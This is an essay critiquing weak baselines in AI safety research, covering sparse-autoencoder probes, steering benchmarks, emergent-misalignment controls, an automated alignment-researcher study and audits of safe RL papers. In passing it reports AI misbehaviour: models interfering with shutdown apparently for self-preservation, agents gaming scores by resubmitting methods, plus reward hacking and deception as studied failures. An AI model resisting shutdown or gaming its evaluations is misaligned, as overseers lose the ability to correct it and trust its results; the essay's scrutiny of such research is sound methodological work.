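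Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a more safety-relevant task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 out of 1 on unfamiliar prompts. Probes with about 20 SAE features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected the SAE probes to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because probes that use only a few features should pick up fewer accidental clues.

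With a baseline that close to perfect, the task could show that SAEs were worse but not that they were better. The SAEs also helped the baseline by exposing a fault in the data. One feature responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They fixed the data before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might also have learned to treat question marks as a sign that a prompt was harmless. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs helped, though they think simpler methods could have found the fault.

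The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority because of these results and similar ones elsewhere. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment did not test the main claim made for SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalize better to unfamiliar data, because using fewer concepts may not help a classifier. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person read the feature labels and remove irrelevant features. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on several failed applications, not just this one, and that a large gap on an important task still counts against SAEs.

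Marks is right that the probing results provide little evidence about whether SAEs describe a model correctly. But they do give someone choosing a monitoring tool good reason to start with a linear probe.

### Steering a model's output

Researchers also steer models with SAE features. For example, they increase the activation of a baseball feature and check whether the model mentions baseball in its answers. The obvious baseline is to ask the model to mention baseball.

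Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran that baseline and many others on two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 500 concepts for each of the four layers they tested. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

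and it is zero if any of the three scores is zero. An answer scoring 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while a fluent answer that never mentions the concept gets nothing. Prompting did best, followed by finetuning (further training on examples). SAEs were not competitive. Among the methods that work on internal activity, only the team's own new method came close to prompting and finetuning, so that particular result needs confirmation from someone else.

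Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench treated SAEs unfairly because it relied on feature labels written by a language model, some of which may have been wrong. They instead matched features to tags that people had given to question-and-answer posts on Stack Exchange, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these changes, SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small number of added parameters, but still worse than prompting.

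The reply also has a baseline problem. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best feature-tag matches that passed their filters, and compared the results with a LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Their result shows that SAEs can steer well when a good feature exists, but there may be no such feature for the particular concept someone needs to steer. They also consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection matters for understanding how SAEs work, but users can benefit from the training without extra work.

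Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, added an even simpler baseline, SAEs with some parts frozen at random values. These scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs. In artificial data with known true features, SAEs recovered only 9% of them. A high score on a standard SAE test is therefore weak evidence that training found real concepts, unless a random version scores much lower.

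As of 2026, the case for SAEs is strongest in exploratory work, such as finding faults in a dataset that nobody thought to look for. But Kantamneni and colleagues found some of the same faults with an ordinary classifier.

### Starting scores and harmless controls

Papers on training language models often use the model's score before training as the baseline. The reported gain is then the final score minus the starting score, so any mistake that lowers the starting score increases the gain.

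*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM RL Claims* (2025) argues that several papers on reinforcement learning understated their models' starting scores. One of those papers had reported that a model improved even when it received random rewards. Understating the starting score exaggerates the gain from training. Suppose a model can solve 55% of a set of maths problems but scores 40% because the marking program does not recognise the format of some of its answers. If it scores 60% after training, the reported gain is 20 points, of which 15 came from learning the expected format.

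Random rewards are still a useful control. If they produce most of the improvement, little of a new method's gain is due to the design of its reward. The control only works if the starting score is right, which a team can check by testing the untrained model with several prompts and comparing the result with its developer's published score.

Research on misbehaviour in language models needs similar controls. In studies of emergent misalignment, researchers train a model on a narrow set of bad examples and find that it gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They usually attribute this to the content of the examples, though any unusual training might make a model somewhat less safe.

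In their position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gave misaligned answers after training on harmless data. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on unpopular tastes in art and design, and separately on toilet-themed text. Of the model's coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after the first training and 4.52% after the second. If a study of the same model found a rate of 8% after training on harmful examples, the harmful content might explain only two or three percentage points of it. These figures come from one small model, so other studies need to measure their own baselines.

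The scoring method can matter even more than the control. Most of these studies use a language model as the judge. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers with different judge models and different rules for scores exactly on the threshold, and the share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Two teams could report rates that differ more than threefold for models that behave identically.

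They propose matching claims to three levels of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something under stated conditions, functional evidence shows that this has harmful effects in realistic use, and causal evidence shows why it happens. In one of their examples, a study found that models interfered with being shut down, apparently to preserve themselves. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to unclear instructions and an incentive to finish the task. The original observation was still correct, but it did not support the self-preservation explanation.

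One objection is that waiting for strong evidence could be dangerous, as it was when governments delayed action on tobacco. Gupta and colleagues answer that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as researchers describe the evidence accurately. This seems right, and running a harmless control takes so little work that it would rarely cause much delay.

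### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports that AI agents could find better ways to fix a model's behaviour than experienced people had proposed. The Anthropic study covers ten failures, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw the scores and tried again.

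The main measure is "safety headroom closed". On each benchmark it is

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the small model's score before the new training and 1 is a perfect score. On one test of whether a model sticks to its source, the baseline was 0.577. A method that raised it to 0.80 would close 0.223/0.423, or 53%, of the headroom. Chen and colleagues then take the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 90%, 90% and 10%, the ordinary average would be 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero.

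The share of the headroom that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success. These figures compare each method with doing nothing, rather than with an existing training method given the same data and computing budget.

The comparison with people comes closer to that. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained it with three seeds.

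| | Human researchers | Automated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 8 hours per idea | Up to 48 hours per failure, for five agents |
| Methods tested per failure | 1 to 7 | 44 to 221 |
| Chance to improve a method after seeing its score | No | Yes |
| Labour or model cost | Up to $1,200 per idea | Up to about $960 per failure |

The last row uses the study's rates of $150 an hour for a person and $4 an hour for an agent and leaves out the cost of training and testing. The people had a larger budget in dollars on most failures, but only a tiny fraction of the agents' budget in number of attempts.

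The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. For disguised harmful requests, it closed 67% of the headroom, compared with 10% for the best human idea. Chen and colleagues point out that the automated score is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150 scores. If random noise in each score had a standard deviation of three points, this bias would average about eight points at most. That is too small to explain the 57-point gap, but it could account for much of a smaller one.

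Feedback probably explains more of the agents' advantage. Any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities scored zero, and on three of the seven failures no human idea scored above zero. Agents could revise a method that failed this check and try again, but people could not. The agents also took an average of 6.4 hours to outscore the best human idea, which suggests that their advantage came largely from repeated attempts rather than better first ideas. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, for the same reason. To test whether agents have better ideas, a study could compare the people's proposals with the agents' first proposals, or let both groups revise their methods after seeing scores.

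In another experiment in the study, Chen and colleagues gave equal budgets to 30 searches that began with a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. This is better evidence that current agents don't need a human starting point, at least for failures with clear benchmarks and a large published literature.

### Tests beyond the target benchmarks

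An agent that tries 150 methods against the same benchmarks may find one that works on those benchmarks and little else. Chen and colleagues therefore kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. They also used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, so it was no longer an independent test of the chosen method. For an independent test they used Petri, a tool in which one language model generates scenarios, exchanges messages with the model under test and checks for bad behaviour. The chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

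A side experiment shows why the extra tests were needed. When the agents could submit only unusual ideas, their best method against flattery closed 34% of the headroom, compared with 23% for an unrestricted search. In the Petri conversations, the unrestricted search did better, and the unusual method was barely better than no training.

The check on general abilities was less strict. It rejected a method only if the method's 95% confidence interval on a test lay entirely below the original model's. On the 200-item instruction-following test, this allowed drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten chosen methods, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. At 70% accuracy, an ordinary significance test would detect a drop of about nine points, so some of these losses were probably real. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse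 in abilities but does not show that they were unchanged.

They also searched the agents' records for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, an automated form of running extra seeds and keeping the best result.

Finally, they had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap in Petri conversations, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 had picked the data by testing more than 50 versions, also with Petri. Anthropic's full training has to serve many purposes that this comparison did not measure, so the small difference in scores is weak evidence that 2,400 examples could replace it.

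### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Chen and colleagues mostly compare a model with itself before training, so greater general ability is unlikely to explain its better safety scores. This explanation is harder to rule out in comparisons between different models. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that many scores rise closely with general ability and the computation used in training. A developer could raise a model's safety score by making it more capable and present this as progress in safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

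The missing baseline is an equally capable model without the new safety method. Suppose that, among existing models, each extra point of general ability comes with half a point on a safety benchmark. A new model scores ten points higher than its predecessor on ability and six points higher on safety. The gain in ability would predict five of those six points, leaving one as possible evidence for the safety method.

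The higher safety score may still reflect a benefit to users, since a more capable model can be safer because it makes fewer mistakes. But the score gives no reason to fund or adopt a particular safety method. *Safetywashing* recommends that safety research focus on goals that researchers can measure separately from general ability.

Some later benchmarks appear to measure something separate from general ability. MASK, from 2025, counts a model as lying when, under pressure, it contradicts what it says in neutral conditions. The MASK paper found that honesty did not improve with model size. But a score that does not follow ability can still measure the wrong thing. Gupta and colleagues note that MASK relies on role-play, which makes it hard to tell deception from following instructions, and that other researchers found systematic flaws in its labels. They also checked DeceptionBench, a similar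 test, and found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to judge the answer. Chen and colleagues used MASK to develop their methods against deception and DeceptionBench as the hidden test, so the separate Petri results are the most important evidence on deception.

### Differences from safe reinforcement learning

In safe RL, the simulator computes the safety cost, so two teams that run the same policy on the same task can agree on how unsafe it was. Language model research has no agreed equivalent. Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which four of nine safety benchmarks did not define what they were meant to measure, and eight of nine had no human baseline. A team can reduce the problem by publishing the model's answers as well as its scores. Others can then use their own judge to score both the new method and the baseline, without training anything.

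Repeating the training is often harder. A safe RL team with a fast simulator can run ten seeds of eight methods in two weeks. Chen and colleagues could run 60 searches for their experiment on human starting points because the models were small and each training run took half an hour. They ran one search per condition when they tested which parts of the system mattered. Removing the agents' shared forum appeared to lower the score from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature review from 29.4% to 20.7%. The complete system's two scores differ by six points, about as much as the forum's apparent effect, and Chen and colleagues treat these results as only suggestive.

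Closed models also limit who can run a missing baseline. Anyone can repeat the SAE comparisons on Gemma 2, because Google released the model and a set of SAEs for it. Nobody outside Anthropic can retrain the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to add a missing baseline. Outsiders can test prompting on a closed model, but probes and SAEs need access to its internal activations. The strongest independent evidence on methods like these will usually come from open models, which may be smaller or older than the ones people most want to make safe.

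## Checking published comparisons and their effect on apparent progress

Most readers can't rerun a safety comparison, but they can check what it left out by reading the paper, its appendices and the benchmark suite's documentation.

### Auditing one paper

A reader checking a comparison can start by copying the paper's main claim word for word, because which omissions matter depends on the wording, and then fill in a record like this one.

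| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Methods | Every comparable method that the introduction or related work names, whether the team ran it, and the reason given if not |
| Tasks | The tasks and difficulty levels run, out of those in the suite |
| Cost limit | Its value, where it came from, and whether an agent that ignores safety breaks it |
| Seeds | The number for each method on each task |
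| Tuning | The settings tried for the new method and for each baseline |
| Checkpoint | Whether the results come from the last version of the policy or a chosen one, and what data guided the choice |
| Violations | The measure, what counts as one violation, and whether it covers training or only the finished policy |

Where the paper gives no answer, write "not stated" instead of "not done", because the code or the authors may supply one.

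It is useful to note which method each gap probably helps, because some choices help the baselines and make the new method's win more convincing. Yun and colleagues, for example, gave the rival method MPS more time to return to safety than they gave their own.

### Five recent safe RL papers

Five papers from December 2025 to November 2026 illustrate how the record works. They are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common any gap is.

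Wagner and colleagues propose SB-TRPO, which requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest available cost reduction and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. PS2-RL, from Yun and colleagues, has a backup policy and a safety layer that corrects each action. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) add a warning signal to PPO-Lagrangian to make VLM-Safe-RL. The signal comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence, such as one about a racing car nearing a barrier.

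*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trains a real robot arm to plug in a USB connector. A network predicts whether the arm's next action is dangerous and how uncertain that prediction is, and a recovery policy takes over if either figure is too high. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) presents POS, a method that estimates the chance that a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, stays safe.

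| Method | Baselines | Tasks | Cost limit | Runs per method on each task | Violations counted in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 10 | 7 from Safety-Gymnasium | 0 | 5 | Last 50 training episodes |
| PS2-RL | 7 | 2 of the team's own | No violation allowed | 10 | 1,000 test episodes per run |
| VLM-Safe-RL | 1 on the first four tasks, more on the racing task | 3 driving, 1 from Bullet-Safety-Gym, 1 racing | 25 | 3, 5 and 10 for driving, 6 for Bullet, 2 to 5 for racing | Test episodes |
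| SEVI | 5 | 2 simulated, 1 real | None set | 5 simulated, 3 real | All of training |
| POS | 5 | 2 maps of one simulated city | None set for POS | 10 | All of training |

The baselines for PS2-RL and SEVI include a version of the team's own method with one part changed or removed.

### Methods left out

Wagner and colleagues ran the most baselines, and they say they left out CRPO, PCRPO and APPO because the code was not public. But *SafeOR-Gym* had reported results for CRPO earlier in 2025, so somebody had a working version. SB-TRPO also already computes and blends the two steps that CRPO chooses between, one that raises reward and one that lowers cost, so the team could have built a simple version of CRPO by switching between those steps instead. The omission probably didn't change which method won, because with a cost limit of zero CRPO would spend nearly all its time lowering cost, but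 the team could have confirmed this with little work.

Ascari and colleagues describe SQRL, which learns to predict the danger of single actions, as closely related to POS, but they did not run it. They object that SQRL assumes an unsafe event ends the episode, which is unrealistic when one car bumps another. But in their own simulated city every violation ends the episode, so the assumption holds in the only setting where they needed it. They also object that SQRL evaluates single actions rather than manoeuvres. That is a good reason to expect POS to do better, and therefore to run the comparison.

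Shithil and Liu did run a version of SQRL, and gave it the same recovery policy as SEVI so that only the prediction of danger differed. But they never trained a robot with an ensemble, in which several networks predict the danger and their disagreement measures the uncertainty. On the USB task under familiar conditions, an ensemble came second to SEVI at telling safe episodes from unsafe ones, with a balanced accuracy of 79% against 84%. They object that ensembles are slow, but the measured delay was 8.2 milliseconds, compared with 2.6 for SEVI, and the arm chose a new action only every 100 milliseconds, so the ensemble would probably have been fast enough. Testing it on the arm would have taken nine more hours of robot time, which is a fair reason to hesitate, but they could have tested it on the two simulated tasks without a robot.

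### Tasks, limits and seeds

Wagner and colleagues say they used two robots on three navigation jobs, which makes six combinations, but their main table has only five because it omits the simplest robot's circling task. One missing task out of eight is unlikely to matter much, though a sentence explaining the omission would have removed the doubt.

The limit of zero matters more. Wagner and colleagues pair it with a "safe reward" score, which counts an episode's reward only if the episode had no violations. They also reran four baselines on four tasks with a limit of 15. When the simplest robot pushed a box, the safe reward of RCPO, an early Lagrangian method, rose from −0.48 to 0.43, higher than SB-TRPO's 0.33. RCPO's share of safe episodes fell from 84% to 60%, compared with 79% for SB-TRPO. When the robot steered to goals, RCPO's safe reward rose from about zero to 1.0 with 71% of episodes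 safe, compared with 1.6 and 68% for SB-TRPO. On a swimming task, RCPO had no safe episodes under the looser limit.

Wagner and colleagues argue that nobody should tune the limit, since a positive limit explicitly permits the harm that the method is supposed to prevent. This is right about the goal but less convincing about training, because a user judges the finished policy by its violations, regardless of the limit used in training. SB-TRPO has a comparable setting, the fraction of cost reduction that it requires, and the team tried values from 0.6 to 0.9 before choosing 0.75. A limit of 1 or 5 might have given the baselines a better compromise than 0 or 15.

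Seed counts need the most careful checking when they vary between tasks. Tetteh and Fleming used three seeds on the easy driving setting, five on the medium one and ten on the hard one. They call an episode catastrophic if its cost exceeds 100, which is four times the limit.

| Driving setting | Seeds | PPO-Lagrangian | VLM-Safe-RL | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | 5.3 to 35.3 points worse |
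| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | 8.8 points better to 14.0 worse |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | 3.2 to 21.8 points better |

The new method has the most seeds on the hard setting, where it helped, and the fewest on the easy setting, where it did harm. A permutation test calculates the fraction of ways to divide the runs into two groups that would give a difference at least as large as the real one. Six runs divide into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Twenty runs divide into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways. The test could therefore give strong evidence of the benefit on the hard setting, but never of the harm on the easy one. An auditor would want to know whether the team chose the seed counts before seeing any results.

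Tetteh and Fleming give readers unusually good information for judging the result. They trained a second set of policies with the same configuration, and its catastrophe rates differed from the first set's by 7 to 8 points, more than half of the 12-point improvement on the hard setting. They also report that 29% of the new method's episodes on that setting had zero cost and almost no reward, compared with 5% for PPO-Lagrangian, so part of the improvement may come from cars that barely drove. The abstract mentions only the hard setting, but the conclusion reports both the hard and easy settings.

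### Tuning and the counting of violations

Ascari and colleagues published the searches behind two of their baselines, which few of the comparisons discussed so far have done. On both maps, they tried 16 combinations of settings for the Lagrangian baseline with three seeds each, and six penalties for a fixed-penalty baseline with five seeds each. At the speeds they measured on a laptop, these 156 runs would take about 24 hours in total, so one laptop can be enough for a careful search of baseline settings on small tasks.

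Publishing the search also lets readers see its main weakness. On the larger map, an agent with no penalty learned to reach the goal, but no agent with a penalty from −0.1 to −1.0 did. If a useful penalty exists, it lies between 0 and −0.1, a range the team did not test. The fixed-penalty baseline on that map is therefore a poor measure of what fixed penalties can do.

Wagner and colleagues ran their baselines at the library's default settings. They write that with a limit of zero, λ can only rise, which makes Lagrangian methods very sensitive to its starting value, but they report PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian with only one starting value, 0.001. Their full table of settings also shows that SB-TRPO used 50 iterations to calculate each update direction, while the TRPO-based baselines used 15. The extra iterations may make no difference, but rerunning two baselines with 50 would test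 this.

Shithil and Liu chose SEVI's two thresholds using 100 validation episodes, then kept them fixed. They do not describe a similar search for SQRL's threshold. They also changed SEVI's thresholds by 20%, but report the effect only on the success rate, not on the number of unsafe events.

The choice of which violations to count can affect a comparison as much as tuning does. One version of POS learns to judge manoeuvres before training starts, using driving data collected earlier, and had 99% fewer violations than the Lagrangian baseline on the smaller map. The version that learns while it drives had 80% fewer. The total appears to cover only the policy's own training run, so it leaves out any accidents during the earlier data collection. The 80% figure is therefore the better guide for a car that has to learn on real streets.

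On the racing task, Tetteh and Fleming show that the choice between two versions of one baseline can reverse a result. With VLM-Safe-RL, 8.0% of episodes were catastrophic, compared with 2.5% for a PPO-Lagrangian baseline with closely matched settings and 18.3% for another with a different starting λ and number of update steps. The new method therefore looks much more dangerous than the first baseline and much safer than the second. Tetteh and Fleming concluded that the comparison provided no evidence about safety, because no policy completed even the first of the track's seven stages and cost mostly reflected how far the car had moved.

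The last step of the audit is to check the paper's claims against its results. Yun and colleagues say in their introduction that PS2-RL was always safe "while exceeding the performance of all baselines". But on the lane-keeping task, two baselines held their speed more accurately, and one matched PS2-RL's position in the lane but was safe in only 30% of episodes. In the results section, they claim only that PS2-RL had the best position and heading among the methods that were always safe, and the numbers support this. They also disclose there that one baseline, CBF-RL, could use only the quadrotor's thrust and not its rotation to avoid the ceiling, which helps explain why its position error was six times as large as PS2-RL's.

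### From one paper to a field

Auditing many papers takes the same record and a few more rules. The auditors need to define the sample before reading, for example as every paper at three named conferences in one year that proposes a safe RL method. They also need a date rule, because a method that appeared a month before the deadline is not a missing baseline. Two people should fill in the record separately for some of the papers and report how often they agreed. To estimate a proportion to within about ten percentage points, they need roughly

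1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 papers.

With five papers, even a gap found in all five would be compatible with a true rate of 55%.

Surveys of other fields suggest what such a count might find. Jordan and colleagues examined the reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 144 with experiments, 131 compared performance on benchmarks and 51 tested how a method works. Much of the field's evidence therefore depends on performance comparisons, though these counts don't show that the comparisons were bad.

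*Benchmarking Crimes* (van der Kouwe et al., 2018) checked 50 systems security papers and found that 12 lacked a proper baseline. If the 50 were a random sample, the true share would lie between about 14% and 37%.

The most worrying result comes from recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or films. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to rerun 18 neural network methods from leading conferences and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. Simpler methods, properly tuned, often beat six of the seven, and the last did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method. Most of the gains reported over the years had been measured against weak baselines.

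None of these surveys measures how often papers on safe RL or language model alignment omit a strong baseline, so they cannot show whether safety papers are better or worse than others, or whether practice is improving. They do show that the problem can be widespread in a field even among papers that passed peer review.

### From omissions to false progress

An omission can mislead a field in several ways, and each calls for a different correction.

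The most direct effect is an inflated gap between a new method and its baseline. Suppose each new method is 2% better than the last, but uneven tuning makes it look 10% better. After five papers, the reported gains compound to 61% and the real ones to 10%. One such inflated gap was the lead of TRADES, an image classifier defence, which disappeared when the baseline's training was stopped early. Rerunning the baseline with proper tuning corrects the error.

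Results can also be accurate but impossible to combine. Four of the five audited papers ran some form of Lagrangian method, but no two papers share a task. A reader who sees five reported improvements may assume that each method improves on the last, when all five could be about equally good. The teams would have to run at least one task in common to resolve this, since more tuning would not help.

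Misdirected effort is harder to measure, because nobody sees the research that a field didn't do. Tetteh and Fleming's paper shows how it can begin. They had fed CLIP's warnings into the rule that adjusts λ, hoping to make the agent careful before a collision. If they had reported only the improvement on the hard setting, other teams would have had good reason to copy the idea. But they also replayed the updates from 189 runs with the warnings removed, which never changed λ by more than 0.0004. On the racing task, CLIP's scores also didn't rise before collisions. The adjustment to λ therefore didn't cause the improvement on the hard setting, and without a test of that component, other groups could have spent months pursuing it.

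Finally, people may rely on a safety claim without knowing which baseline it was measured against. SEVI had 57% fewer unsafe events than SQRL on the USB task, and 73% fewer than a method with no recovery policy. Someone deciding whether to let the arm learn unattended needs the absolute count, which was 15 unsafe events in a three-hour session, or about one every 12 minutes. For such decisions, absolute counts are more useful than any comparison, and they don't depend on which baselines the team chose.

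### Why the gaps arise

The time and computation that experiments require explain some gaps well. SEVI's hardware comparison ran six methods for three three-hour sessions each, a total of 54 hours on one robot arm. Three runs per method were enough to show a large effect. SEVI had 15 unsafe events and SQRL had 35, and the 95% interval for the difference is about 12 to 28. Jordan and colleagues give cost and complexity as reasons why few teams have adopted more rigorous methods, and estimate that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times the computation of many highly cited studies.

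Limited resources can't explain omissions that would have been easy to fix, such as not testing a wider range of penalties when the experiment could run on a laptop. Convenience probably explains more of these. Teams run the baselines that come with their library at the default settings and leave out methods that would take a week to reimplement.

Page limits are a weak explanation for missing baselines, seeds and benchmarks, because appendices have plenty of space and the audited papers already use them for long tables of settings, searches and extra results. Page limits do affect what busy readers see, since an unfavourable result in an appendix gets less attention than a favourable one in an abstract.

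People most often attribute these gaps to incentives. An audit could test this explanation by recording which method each gap favours across a hundred papers. Gaps caused only by haste or expense should favour the baselines about as often as the new method, while gaps caused by the wish to publish a win should mostly favour the new method. Most of the gaps in these five papers seem to favour the new method, but the sample is far too small, and one auditor's judgement of direction too unreliable, to settle the question.

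### Remedies

Some conferences use checklists that ask authors to confirm they reported details such as settings and the number of runs. NeurIPS introduced one in 2019, together with a policy encouraging authors to submit code. According to the organisers' report by Pineau and colleagues, the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to about three quarters in a year. Because NeurIPS made both changes at once, nobody can tell how much the checklist contributed. More code makes audits easier, but a reporting checklist does not make a comparison fair, because a team can truthfully confirm that it used three seeds and default baselines. Asking for the audit record, with every named method marked as run or not run, would at least let reviewers see omissions.

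Preregistration means writing down the methods, tasks, seeds and measures before the final runs. The best evidence for it comes from psychology, where some journals accept a study on its plan alone. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens reported in 2021 that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but in only 44% of 71 papers accepted this way. Researchers may choose the second route for riskier ideas, which could explain part of the difference, but a gap of 52 points suggests that ordinary publication hides many failures. It is uncertain whether the effect would be as large in machine learning, where a team can secretly run an experiment before registering it much more easily than a psychologist can. Preregistration also suits the final comparison better than the months of exploration before it. It would take almost no extra work and would have answered the question about Tetteh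 and Fleming's seeds.

Independent reruns have the strongest record of finding false progress. They exposed the weak baselines in recommender systems. The 2019 tests that contradicted CPO's earlier ranking were only partly independent, because the two teams shared a member. But reruns come late, often after other groups have built on the result, and researchers get little career credit for them. They are most practical for small experiments. Running ten seeds each of POS and its Lagrangian baseline on the smaller map would take a little over four hours on the laptop that Ascari and colleagues used, so a reviewer could do it overnight. Repeating the SEVI comparison with SQRL would require a robot arm, hundreds of human demonstrations and 18 hours of supervised training.

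Publishing the cost and reward of every episode would help most with comparisons that nobody can combine. Wagner and colleagues supply a single command that repeats a set of runs, and Ascari and colleagues released their code, but downloading their results would take less time than running their code. However, sharing results could lead many papers to reuse the same badly tuned baseline runs. A shared collection would therefore need someone to rerun a sample of its entries, and a way for a baseline's inventors to submit better settings.
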